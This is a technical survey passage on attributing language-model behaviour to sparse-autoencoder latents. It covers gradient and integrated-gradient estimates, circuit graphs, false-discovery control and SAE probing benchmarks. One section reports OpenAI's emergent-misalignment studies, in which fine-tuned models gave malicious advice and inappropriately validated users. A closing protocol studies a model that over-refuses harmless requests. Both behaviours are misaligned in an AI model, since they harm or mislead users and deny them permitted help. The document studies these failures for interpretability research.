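The usual shortcut is to approximate the ablation's effect with a first-order Taylor expansion. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, uses this shortcut without the SAE's encoder. It takes the latent's strength to be the projection $d_i \cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt. Mean ablation then changes this projection to $d_i \cdot \bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average activation over many prompts.

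Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_t$. As the activation moves along $d_i$, the loss changes at the rate $g_t \cdot d_i$. Multiplying this rate by the distance moved gives

$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx (g_t \cdot d_i)\,(d_i \cdot \bar x - d_i \cdot x_t) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big(d_i \cdot (x_t - \bar x)\big).$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give $g_t$ for every token. Scoring a latent then takes only two dot products per token, so it is feasible to score 2 million latents.

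The score is large only if the loss is sensitive to the latent's direction and the activation differs from its average along that direction. Suppose latent A has a gradient of −2 and a difference of 0, while latent B has a gradient of −0.5 and a difference of 3. Their attributions are 0 and 1.5. Ranking by gradient alone would put A first, because A could have made the completion much more probable. But A was at its usual level, so it contributed nothing unusual to this completion. The gradient is therefore better for choosing a latent to steer with, and attribution is better for explaining what happened in a given completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on completions the model sampled, because those are the only completions its latents produced.

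Without the encoder, the projection includes interference from every active feature whose direction overlaps with $d_i$, so a latent that the SAE sets to zero can still receive an attribution. However, the first-order estimate often correctly predicts whether an ablation will help or hurt. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that gradients predicted the right sign for 91 to 97% of single-latent ablations that had any effect.

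### When the gradient is nearly flat

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays about the same all the way to the baseline. Suppose the loss depends on a latent's strength $z$ as

$$L(z) = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

At $z = 4$ the completion has a probability of 98.2% and a loss of 0.018. At a baseline of 0 the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693, so ablating the latent raises the loss by 0.675. The slope at 4 is only −0.018, because the latent has already made the completion nearly certain and small changes in it barely affect the loss. The slope therefore gives an estimate of $0.018 \times 4 = 0.072$, about a ninth of the true effect.

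Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for the inputs of a network, averages the slope over the whole path from the baseline $\bar z$ to the actual value:

$$-(z - \bar z) \int_0^1 L'\big(\bar z + \alpha (z - \bar z)\big)\, d\alpha = L(\bar z) - L(z).$$

This equals the true effect by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer has to approximate the integral with a limited number of points, and the result depends on where they are placed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses ten points starting at the baseline, which would overshoot slightly here. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. The table shows what each method gives in this example.

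| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Gradient at 4 | 0.072 |
| Gradient and curvature at 4 | 0.213 |
| Gradient and curvature, in five steps | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points from 0 to 3.6 | 0.774 |
| Integrated gradients, midpoints of ten steps | 0.673 |
| True effect | 0.675 |

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag first-order estimates that could be badly wrong. They divide the term's size by the first-order estimate and treat a ratio near 1 or above as a warning. In the example the ratio is about 2. They recommend scoring all components with the gradient, then correcting only those with a high ratio, because each correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. The five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.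 Most of the error came from nonlinearities in later layers rather than from the component itself, so corrections based only on the component's own activation function made the estimates worse. They leave open how much extra curvature an SAE's encoder adds.

Choosing a different output to attribute can also help. If only two completions are possible, with probabilities $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, the difference between their log probabilities is exactly $z$. Ablation changes this difference by 4, which matches the first-order estimate. Real models have many possible completions and many nonlinear layers, so comparing two completions only partly solves the problem.

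Flat regions inside the network are harder to avoid. When one token receives nearly all of an attention head's attention, small changes to the head's inputs barely affect where it attends, even if a large change would redirect its attention. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps.

They also describe false negatives, which occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01 and the component drops far down the ranking. To reduce this error, they make a separate estimate with the gradient blocked at each layer in turn, then average the absolute values. They still test the highest-ranked components with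 real patching, which removes false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to get a statistical limit on what the ranking missed.

### Two features that can each do the job

Even exact ablations can miss a cause if the model has a backup for it. The table gives examples with two features, each at strength 1 with a baseline of 0. In the first row, either feature alone is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. In the second, both are necessary, and in the third, each contributes half.

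| Output | Removing one | Adding one to neither | Removing both | Integrated gradients, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed: $\max(0, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half: $(z_1 + z_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When either feature is enough to produce the output, ablating each one separately has no effect, although together they produce the whole output. The gradient is also zero, because the output is flat at $z_1 + z_2 = 2$. When both features are needed, the separate effects add up to 2, twice the real total. The effects of single ablations add up to the real total only if the effect of one feature doesn't depend on whether the other is present.

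This is a second independence assumption, about how features' effects combine, and it is separate from a factorised prior's assumption about how often features occur together. When two features that occur independently are both present, each can still compensate if the other is removed.

If both features move from the baseline together, integrated gradients assigns credits that sum to the correct total, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But it gives each feature 0.5 in all three rows, so the credits don't show whether removing one feature would matter. The way credit is shared is also partly a convention. For the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan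 and colleagues say that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes both removing components from a normal run and restoring them in a corrupted one. These interventions correspond to the table's "removing one" and "adding one" columns, which together distinguish all three cases. Testing every pair of latents would be more direct, but 2 million latents form about 2 trillion pairs.

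Redundancy in language models can hide a component's importance when researchers ablate it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Feature splitting could add to the problem, since several latents may carry nearly the same information and each can look unimportant when ablated alone.

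### From activation differences to attribution at OpenAI

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In one later example, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the responsible latents by comparing GPT-4o before and after such training. They ran both versions on 44 prompts, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased most. They then steered the model with each one and had another model grade the answers. After adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers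 were incoherent, they selected the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. In the study's tests, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment.

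However, the change in activation poorly predicted which latents would matter most. The ten selected latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation. Wang and colleagues found them by steering with 1,000 candidates, so they could not have selected a latent outside that set.

Ranking latents by how much their activity increased also excludes those that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity decreased most. The one with the largest decrease is most active where an assistant's reply begins. Restoring it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, when researchers suppressed the latents one at a time in the original model, many of those that had best restored good behaviour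 caused little misalignment. This would be expected if several latents can each keep the model well behaved, but the study did not test combinations and describes the latents only as protective.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to address two limits of the earlier method. The latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, and the comparison requires two closely related models. Attribution needs only one, provided that it sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. They sampled one completion of each kind, $C$ and $C'$, calculated the attribution of every latent for both, and took the difference. Because both completions follow the same prompt, the activations $x_t$ are identical and only the gradients differ:

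$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t - g'_t) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big(d_i \cdot (x_t - \bar x)\big).$$

Here $\delta_{i,t}$ is the first-order estimate, and $g_t$ and $g'_t$ are the gradients for the two completions. They averaged this difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. A latent scores highly if its departure from average favoured the bad completion over the good one. It scores zero if it made both completions more probable by the same amount.

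The first case used a model trained to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. The second used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs inappropriately, with 148 pairs. In each case, the researchers compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference with the 100 that had the largest activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered the misaligned model away from each latent and the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the results. In both cases, more of the latents selected by attribution could reduce or produce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger than that of the latents selected by activation.

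The same latent ranked first by attribution difference in both cases. It also increased the bad behaviour more than any other latent in either set, raising misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. The tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it activates most strongly on heated political argument. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

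These results are good evidence that attribution selects better latents for steering, because the steering test was separate from both rankings. They are weaker evidence about what caused the original completions. Steering towards a latent shows only what the latent could do, which is also a limitation of gradients. Steering the misaligned model away from the latent is closer to an ablation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" that can make answers incoherent. The provocative latent may control a general tone that both kinds of bad answer share, and if so, the name "misalignment feature" would be too strong.

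### Graphs of features

Researchers connect latents in different layers into a graph to show how a latent influenced the output, since a single score doesn't show this. Each node is a latent at one token, and each edge is an estimate of how much one node affects another.

Marks and colleagues built such graphs, called sparse feature circuits, from SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", they measured the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". They estimated how this difference would change if each latent took its value from the other prompt, kept the latents with large effects, and then did the same for the edges. They used integrated gradients because the plain gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

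A graph of latents alone would leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so Marks and colleagues include each activation's reconstruction error as a separate node. The error node's attribution measures how much of the behaviour passes through what the dictionary doesn't explain. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in their SAEs.

The test of a circuit set every node outside it to its average and measured how much of the model's performance on the task remained. In subject–verb agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. The test left the first two layers intact, and the comparison overstates the latents' advantage over neurons because one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance, more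 than removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did.

The circuits were also useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person inspected the circuit and ablated the latents that seemed irrelevant to the task. This required no new labelled examples and raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%, and worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%.

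### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An edge between SAE latents on either side of an MLP is valid only for the prompt that produced it, because the MLP between them is nonlinear. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input it learns to predict the MLP's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies transcoders to models of cell data, gives the loss as

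$$\|\hat x - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

If we ignore attention and normalisation, the direct effect of transcoder latent $i$ on a later latent $j$ is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $e_j$ holds latent $j$'s encoder weights. The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only the strength $z_i$ varies. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this to answer general questions that patching on a single text could not, such as which latents could activate a latent that responded to a Polish surname in that text.

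In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to attribution graphs. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which simplifies the graph. For a given prompt, they also held the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their observed values, so a latent's input before its threshold is the sum of the edges that lead to it.

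Two redundant latents can both appear in the graph, because an edge measures what a latent adds, not what would happen without it. But the graph doesn't directly show that either latent alone would have been enough.

With transcoders replacing all its MLPs, an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error node, which makes the outputs match exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the transcoders work the way the model does. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so if a latent receives an input of 5, with 4 from other latents and 1 from an error node, a fifth of its input can't be traced any further back.

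Evidence for an attribution has to come from interventions on the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Setting the latents for the final 6 to the negative of their usual strength changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Doing the same for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues found that most interventions had effects in the direction their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

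An attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes still have to be interpreted. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for open-weights models that lets researchers set latents to chosen values and check the graph's predictions.

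Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph shows almost no influence from the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" affects the output mainly through attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain.

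## Selecting features from many candidates and testing the selection

A search through a large dictionary will turn up latents that match a behaviour by chance. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 2 million latents responds differently to positive and negative film reviews. At a significance threshold of 0.001, about 2,000 latents would pass even if none had anything to do with sentiment. Overlap between latents doesn't change this expected number, but it makes the false positives come in groups of similar latents, which can look like corroboration.

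### Tokens are not independent samples

Counting every token as a separate observation makes the problem much worse, because tokens from one text share a subject, an author and a style. Suppose there are 100 reviews of 1,000 tokens each, with one sentiment label per review, and a latent's strengths on any two tokens of the same review have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of an average is then $1 + 999 \times 0.05 \approx 51$ times what it would be with independent tokens, so the 100,000 tokens carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. A test that assumes independent tokens understates the standard error by a factor of about 7, and an unrelated latent would pass it at the 0.001 level about 64% of the time.

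The remedy is to reduce each text to one number per latent, such as its activation at the last token or its maximum activation over all tokens, and to count texts instead of tokens as samples. Any split into training and test data should also put all of a text's tokens in the same set.

### Sparse probing and the lasso

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity, and a sparse probe uses only a few latents. To choose the latents, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, calculated each latent's average activation in the two classes and kept the $k$ latents with the largest differences. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those latents.

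The lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, can also do the selection itself. With labels $y_n = \pm 1$ and latent strengths $z_n$, it minimises

$$\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^N \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_n(\beta_0 + \beta \cdot z_n)}\big) + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i| ,$$

and the penalty sets most of the coefficients $\beta_i$ to exactly zero.

These approaches can choose quite different latents. Comparing averages scores each latent separately, so near-duplicates can take up all $k$ places. The lasso fits all the latents together and tends to keep one of the duplicates, but a small change can switch which one. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) fitted a lasso probe that kept about 1,400 of 32,768 latents. They had to fix the random seed because the selection otherwise changed between fits. Neither approach estimates how many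 latents were selected by chance.

### Controlling the share of false finds

The strictest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 2 million latents, a threshold of $0.05 / 2{,}000{,}000 = 2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ keeps the chance of any false positives below 5%, but it also rejects many real latents with modest effects. Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the selected latents.

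The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest rank $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m},$$

where $q$ is the target rate. It then selects the first $i$ latents. If 500 of 2 million latents pass at $q = 0.1$, the cutoff is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. About 50 unrelated latents would fall below that by chance, which is 10% of 500. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

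A latent can pass without adding anything of its own. A "film length" latent might be associated with bad reviews only because it often appears together with a "boring" latent. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, test whether a latent carries information about the label beyond what the other latents carry. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an artificial copy of each latent, its knockoff, without looking at the labels. Swapping any latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged.
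2. Fit one lasso to the originals and knockoffs together, which gives each latent a coefficient $\beta_j$ and its knockoff a coefficient $\tilde\beta_j$.
3. Compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, which is positive if the original was more useful than its copy.
4. Find the smallest threshold $\tau$ at which
$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q ,$$
and select every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$.

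The last step works because an irrelevant latent and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative for that latent. The number of large negative values so estimates how many irrelevant latents have large positive values. At $q = 0.1$ the procedure selects either no latents or at least ten, because even with no large negative values the fraction is one divided by the number selected.

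### Knockoffs for latents that are mostly zero

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Estimating how all the latents vary together would have needed far more data, so the study kept only the 512 with the highest average activity. This filter doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't compromise FDR control, but it can discard rare, informative latents. At a 10% FDR target, the procedure selected 129 latents with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

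The guarantee requires knockoffs with the right distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were Gaussian. Latent strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked latent, for example, was active on 5.2% of sentences, with an average strength of 0.161 across all sentences. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be negative at least 40% of the time and almost never exactly zero. The mismatch is smaller for seven of the top ten latents, which were active on 56 to 74% of sentences, but an exact zero still shows which column is the original.

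This mismatch can produce false finds. Suppose latent A has a strength between 1 and 10 on sentences with praise and is zero elsewhere, latent B is 1 whenever A is active and zero otherwise, and the label depends only on whether A is active. Given A, latent B adds no information, so selecting it would be a mistake. A correct knockoff of B would be identical to B, so neither would have an advantage. A Gaussian knockoff matches only B's average, variance and correlations, so it only approximates B's on-off pattern. The regression tends to give B more weight than this knockoff, because B tracks the label more closely than A's varying strength does, and so $W_B$ tends to be positive. A better model of the latents would treat whether a latent is active separately from its strength, as a spike-and-slab prior does. Researchers could also test the Gaussian version by generating labels from a known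 set of latents and counting how many other latents it selects.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but knockoffs limit false discoveries, not misses. Two near-duplicate latents can each look unnecessary because the other is present. Enkhbayar also calls latents with strongly negative $W$ misleading, although irrelevant latents are expected to produce such values. The average $W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average magnitude of $W$ among the rest, but any threshold on $W$ would produce such a gap, even in noise. The only reported accuracy, 77.4%, comes from the training data. The 129 selected latents are a reasonable set of candidates, but their error rate could be above 10%.

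### Associations that do not carry over to interventions

Even a perfect FDR procedure controls only errors about association, and Guo and colleagues prove that associations in natural text don't in general determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, an activation has two entries that are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly and implies that adding 1 to that entry will raise the output by 1, but steering along it has no effect. No amount of natural text would reveal this, because the data would look the same if the output depended only on the first entry.

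To see how much this matters in practice, they used public SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts, using an importance test called FDFI with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and measured effects on 1,755 other prompts. For each latent, they fitted a probe to predict the log probability of the answer from the latent's direction at the final token. The median ratio of the gradient-based attribution to the probe's coefficient ranged from 2.8% to 4.6% across the models. When they steered by small amounts, the actual changes closely matched the attributions.

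The probes were even worse at predicting the effect of ablating a single latent, getting the sign right in 17 to 35% of the cases where the ablation had any effect. These rates are below half because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution, but the probe predicted almost no effect from ablating them, nearly always because they never fired at the final token, the only one the probe read.

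Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing up to ten latents per task. In every combination of model and task, ablating the latents with the highest attributions changed the output on held-out prompts more than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Attribution did better than FDFI on average in three of the four models and worse in Gemma-2-2B. They added this comparison to their plan after seeing their main results but before running it. The attributions were no longer accurate for most latents when the interventions were large, at five times a latent's maximum observed strength.

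### Explaining the probe or explaining the model

An attribution can also fail because it explains the wrong system. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They then scored the latents with SHAP, which averages each latent's contribution over the orders in which latents can be added, as the Shapley–Shubik method does. These scores describe which latents the probes rely on. To test whether GPT-2 relies on the same ones, they steered 116 latents at the last token and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

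The SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of GPT-2's response when the probe was linear, and 0.28 when it was a small neural network. Both correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The scores didn't predict the direction of the response with either probe, but the linear probe's weights did, with a correlation of 0.41. For the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a plain gradient method agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with GPT-2's behaviour. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that a latent is important to the model's behaviour. When the researchers repeated the test on random draws of 20 latents, no association was significant after correction, so even these modest correlations are uncertain.

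These results are evidence against treating a probe's explanation as an explanation of the model. They are less relevant to attributions computed from the model's own output, like those in OpenAI's study of misaligned completions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. They scored the methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the probability that a method ranks a latent whose activity changed above one whose activity didn't, and guessing scores 0.5. SHAP reached 0.79 when they added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 when they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect.

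### Random latents as a control

Almost any edit to an activation changes the output a little, so an intervention needs a comparison. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) provides one for latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 and eight datasets on general knowledge, science, medicine and fact-checking, with 60% of the questions for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

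Classifiers that read up to 1,000 latents at the final token of the prompt told wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715. But a latent can predict errors simply because it responds to the letter of the correct option or the format of the prompt. To check for this, the researchers repeated the questions with different wordings and option orders. They scored each latent on how much it depended on the answer letter, the wording, the order, and the text's topic or length, and removed any latent above the 80th percentile on any of the four. This and other filters reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. From these they kept the best 300, and then the 55 that most clearly pointed towards or away from the correct answer.

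On the test questions, they zeroed each latent, set it to its average, or raised it, and did the same to random active latents. The margin in the table is the correct answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| | Selected latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on question or option text | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
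| Share of wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Answers changed from wrong to right | 35 | 8 |
| Answers changed from right to wrong | 36 | 13 |
| Average size of the change, final token only | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected latents had more influence than random ones on the question and option text, but less at the final token. Editing them made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. The random latents differed from the selected ones in how often they were active and in the size of the edit. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size and context of the edits, a clear difference in margin remained only for the option text. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options could also reverse the direction of an effect.

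In the same tests, latents from an adapted version of HalluSAE, a published method for detecting false statements, changed the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than any others. But they didn't correct significantly more answers, and 95.5% of them failed the screen for letter, format and topic. A latent can therefore have a large effect on the output but little to do with knowing the answer.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

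If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect, particularly when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting basketball players' names and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

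To imitate a practitioner choosing among several tools, the researchers trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on the raw activations for each task and used whichever did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no average gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When some labels were wrong, the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

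SAE probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

The conclusion depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. An SAE probe that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they could also use the whole text, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%.

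In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs, including on a safety-related probing task, and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts. According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), they found that four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and that prompting and fine-tuning were both better for steering.

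The losses of SAE probes when data are plentiful are unsurprising, because a code computed from an activation can't contain more information than the activation. The results with scarce data count more against SAEs, since a good set of concepts should help most there. Engels, who worked on the probing study, takes its results as a sign that SAEs may not capture the concepts the model uses. The joint paper is more cautious and notes that even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

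### Benchmarks that rank SAEs unreliably

Better SAEs might close the gap, but researchers need a way to recognise them. The standard set of tests is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures by repeating them on the same SAE, following SAEs through training and using synthetic data with known features.

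Two of the measures test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others alone, and both failed badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data and measures how much of the bias goes away when researchers ablate the latents linked to that bias. On synthetic data, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. At its usual setting, its scores did not correlate with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

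The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. With one latent per probe, an accuracy difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is larger than the noise from rerunning the test. In the older version, which has five datasets, the difference has to be 0.035. The larger test was still poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

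BeFOND's lead of 1.5 percentage points in single-latent classification is well above the noise of the test itself, but results could also vary between training runs. The lead is also over another sparse method, so it doesn't show that sparse probes perform as well as ordinary ones.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results are limited because they come from detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept in advance. Many tools can use a named concept. SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they supply a long list of candidates that people can read.

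Their main example is a study in which Movva and colleagues investigated what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, the same approach revealed that the human ratings used to train chatbots tended to be higher for toxic responses and lower for responses that stressed environmental sustainability.

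By the same argument, an unreliable latent can still be useful. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests can still suggest that concept to researchers, who can then label new headlines for it directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could consider the known concepts more important, and they don't rule out that SAEs will improve there. Simple probes can also lead to discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones, but they could have learned the same by running a logistic regression over ordinary text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. However, a single probe gives only one direction, while an SAE can separate several causes.

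The distinction convincingly describes where SAEs are most likely to be useful. Multiple comparisons matter more in a search for unknown concepts, because it tests thousands of candidates with no prior reason to expect any of them. The selected features therefore need to be tested on fresh data.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a chat model sometimes refuses harmless requests, and a researcher wants to know which of 2 million latents contribute to the refusals. The researcher has 3,000 harmless requests, half of which the model refuses.

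1. **Split the requests.** Put 1,800 in a selection set, 600 in a ranking set and 600 in a test set, and keep rewordings of the same request together.
2. **Reduce the candidates without the labels.** Record each latent's maximum strength on each request, and drop latents that are active on fewer than 20 requests in the selection set. Suppose 40,000 remain.
3. **Control false finds.** Shuffle the refusal labels among the requests many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. This gives a p-value for each latent without assuming that its strengths are Gaussian. Then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%. If 400 latents pass, the cutoff is 0.001, the same as in the film-review example, but with 40,000 candidates it lets through about 40 chance finds instead of 2,000.
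4. **Rank by likely effect.** In the ranking set, remove latents that follow a request's length, format or topic. Order the others by their attribution for the refusal, keep the top 20 and make no further changes to the list.
5. **Intervene on the test set.** Ablate all 20 together and count the refusals. Do the same with 99 random sets of 20 latents that are active about as often and as strongly. If the chosen set prevents more refusals than every random one, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 100. The comparison takes about 60,000 runs of the model. Testing the 20 as one set avoids another correction for multiple tests, and it can reveal latents that stand in for one another.
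6. **Look for damage and try a simpler tool.** Check whether the model now answers harmful requests that it used to refuse. Then repeat the test with a single direction from a linear probe on the raw activations, and with an instruction in the prompt. If either works as well, the researcher has no reason to use the latents for control, though they may still help to explain the refusals.
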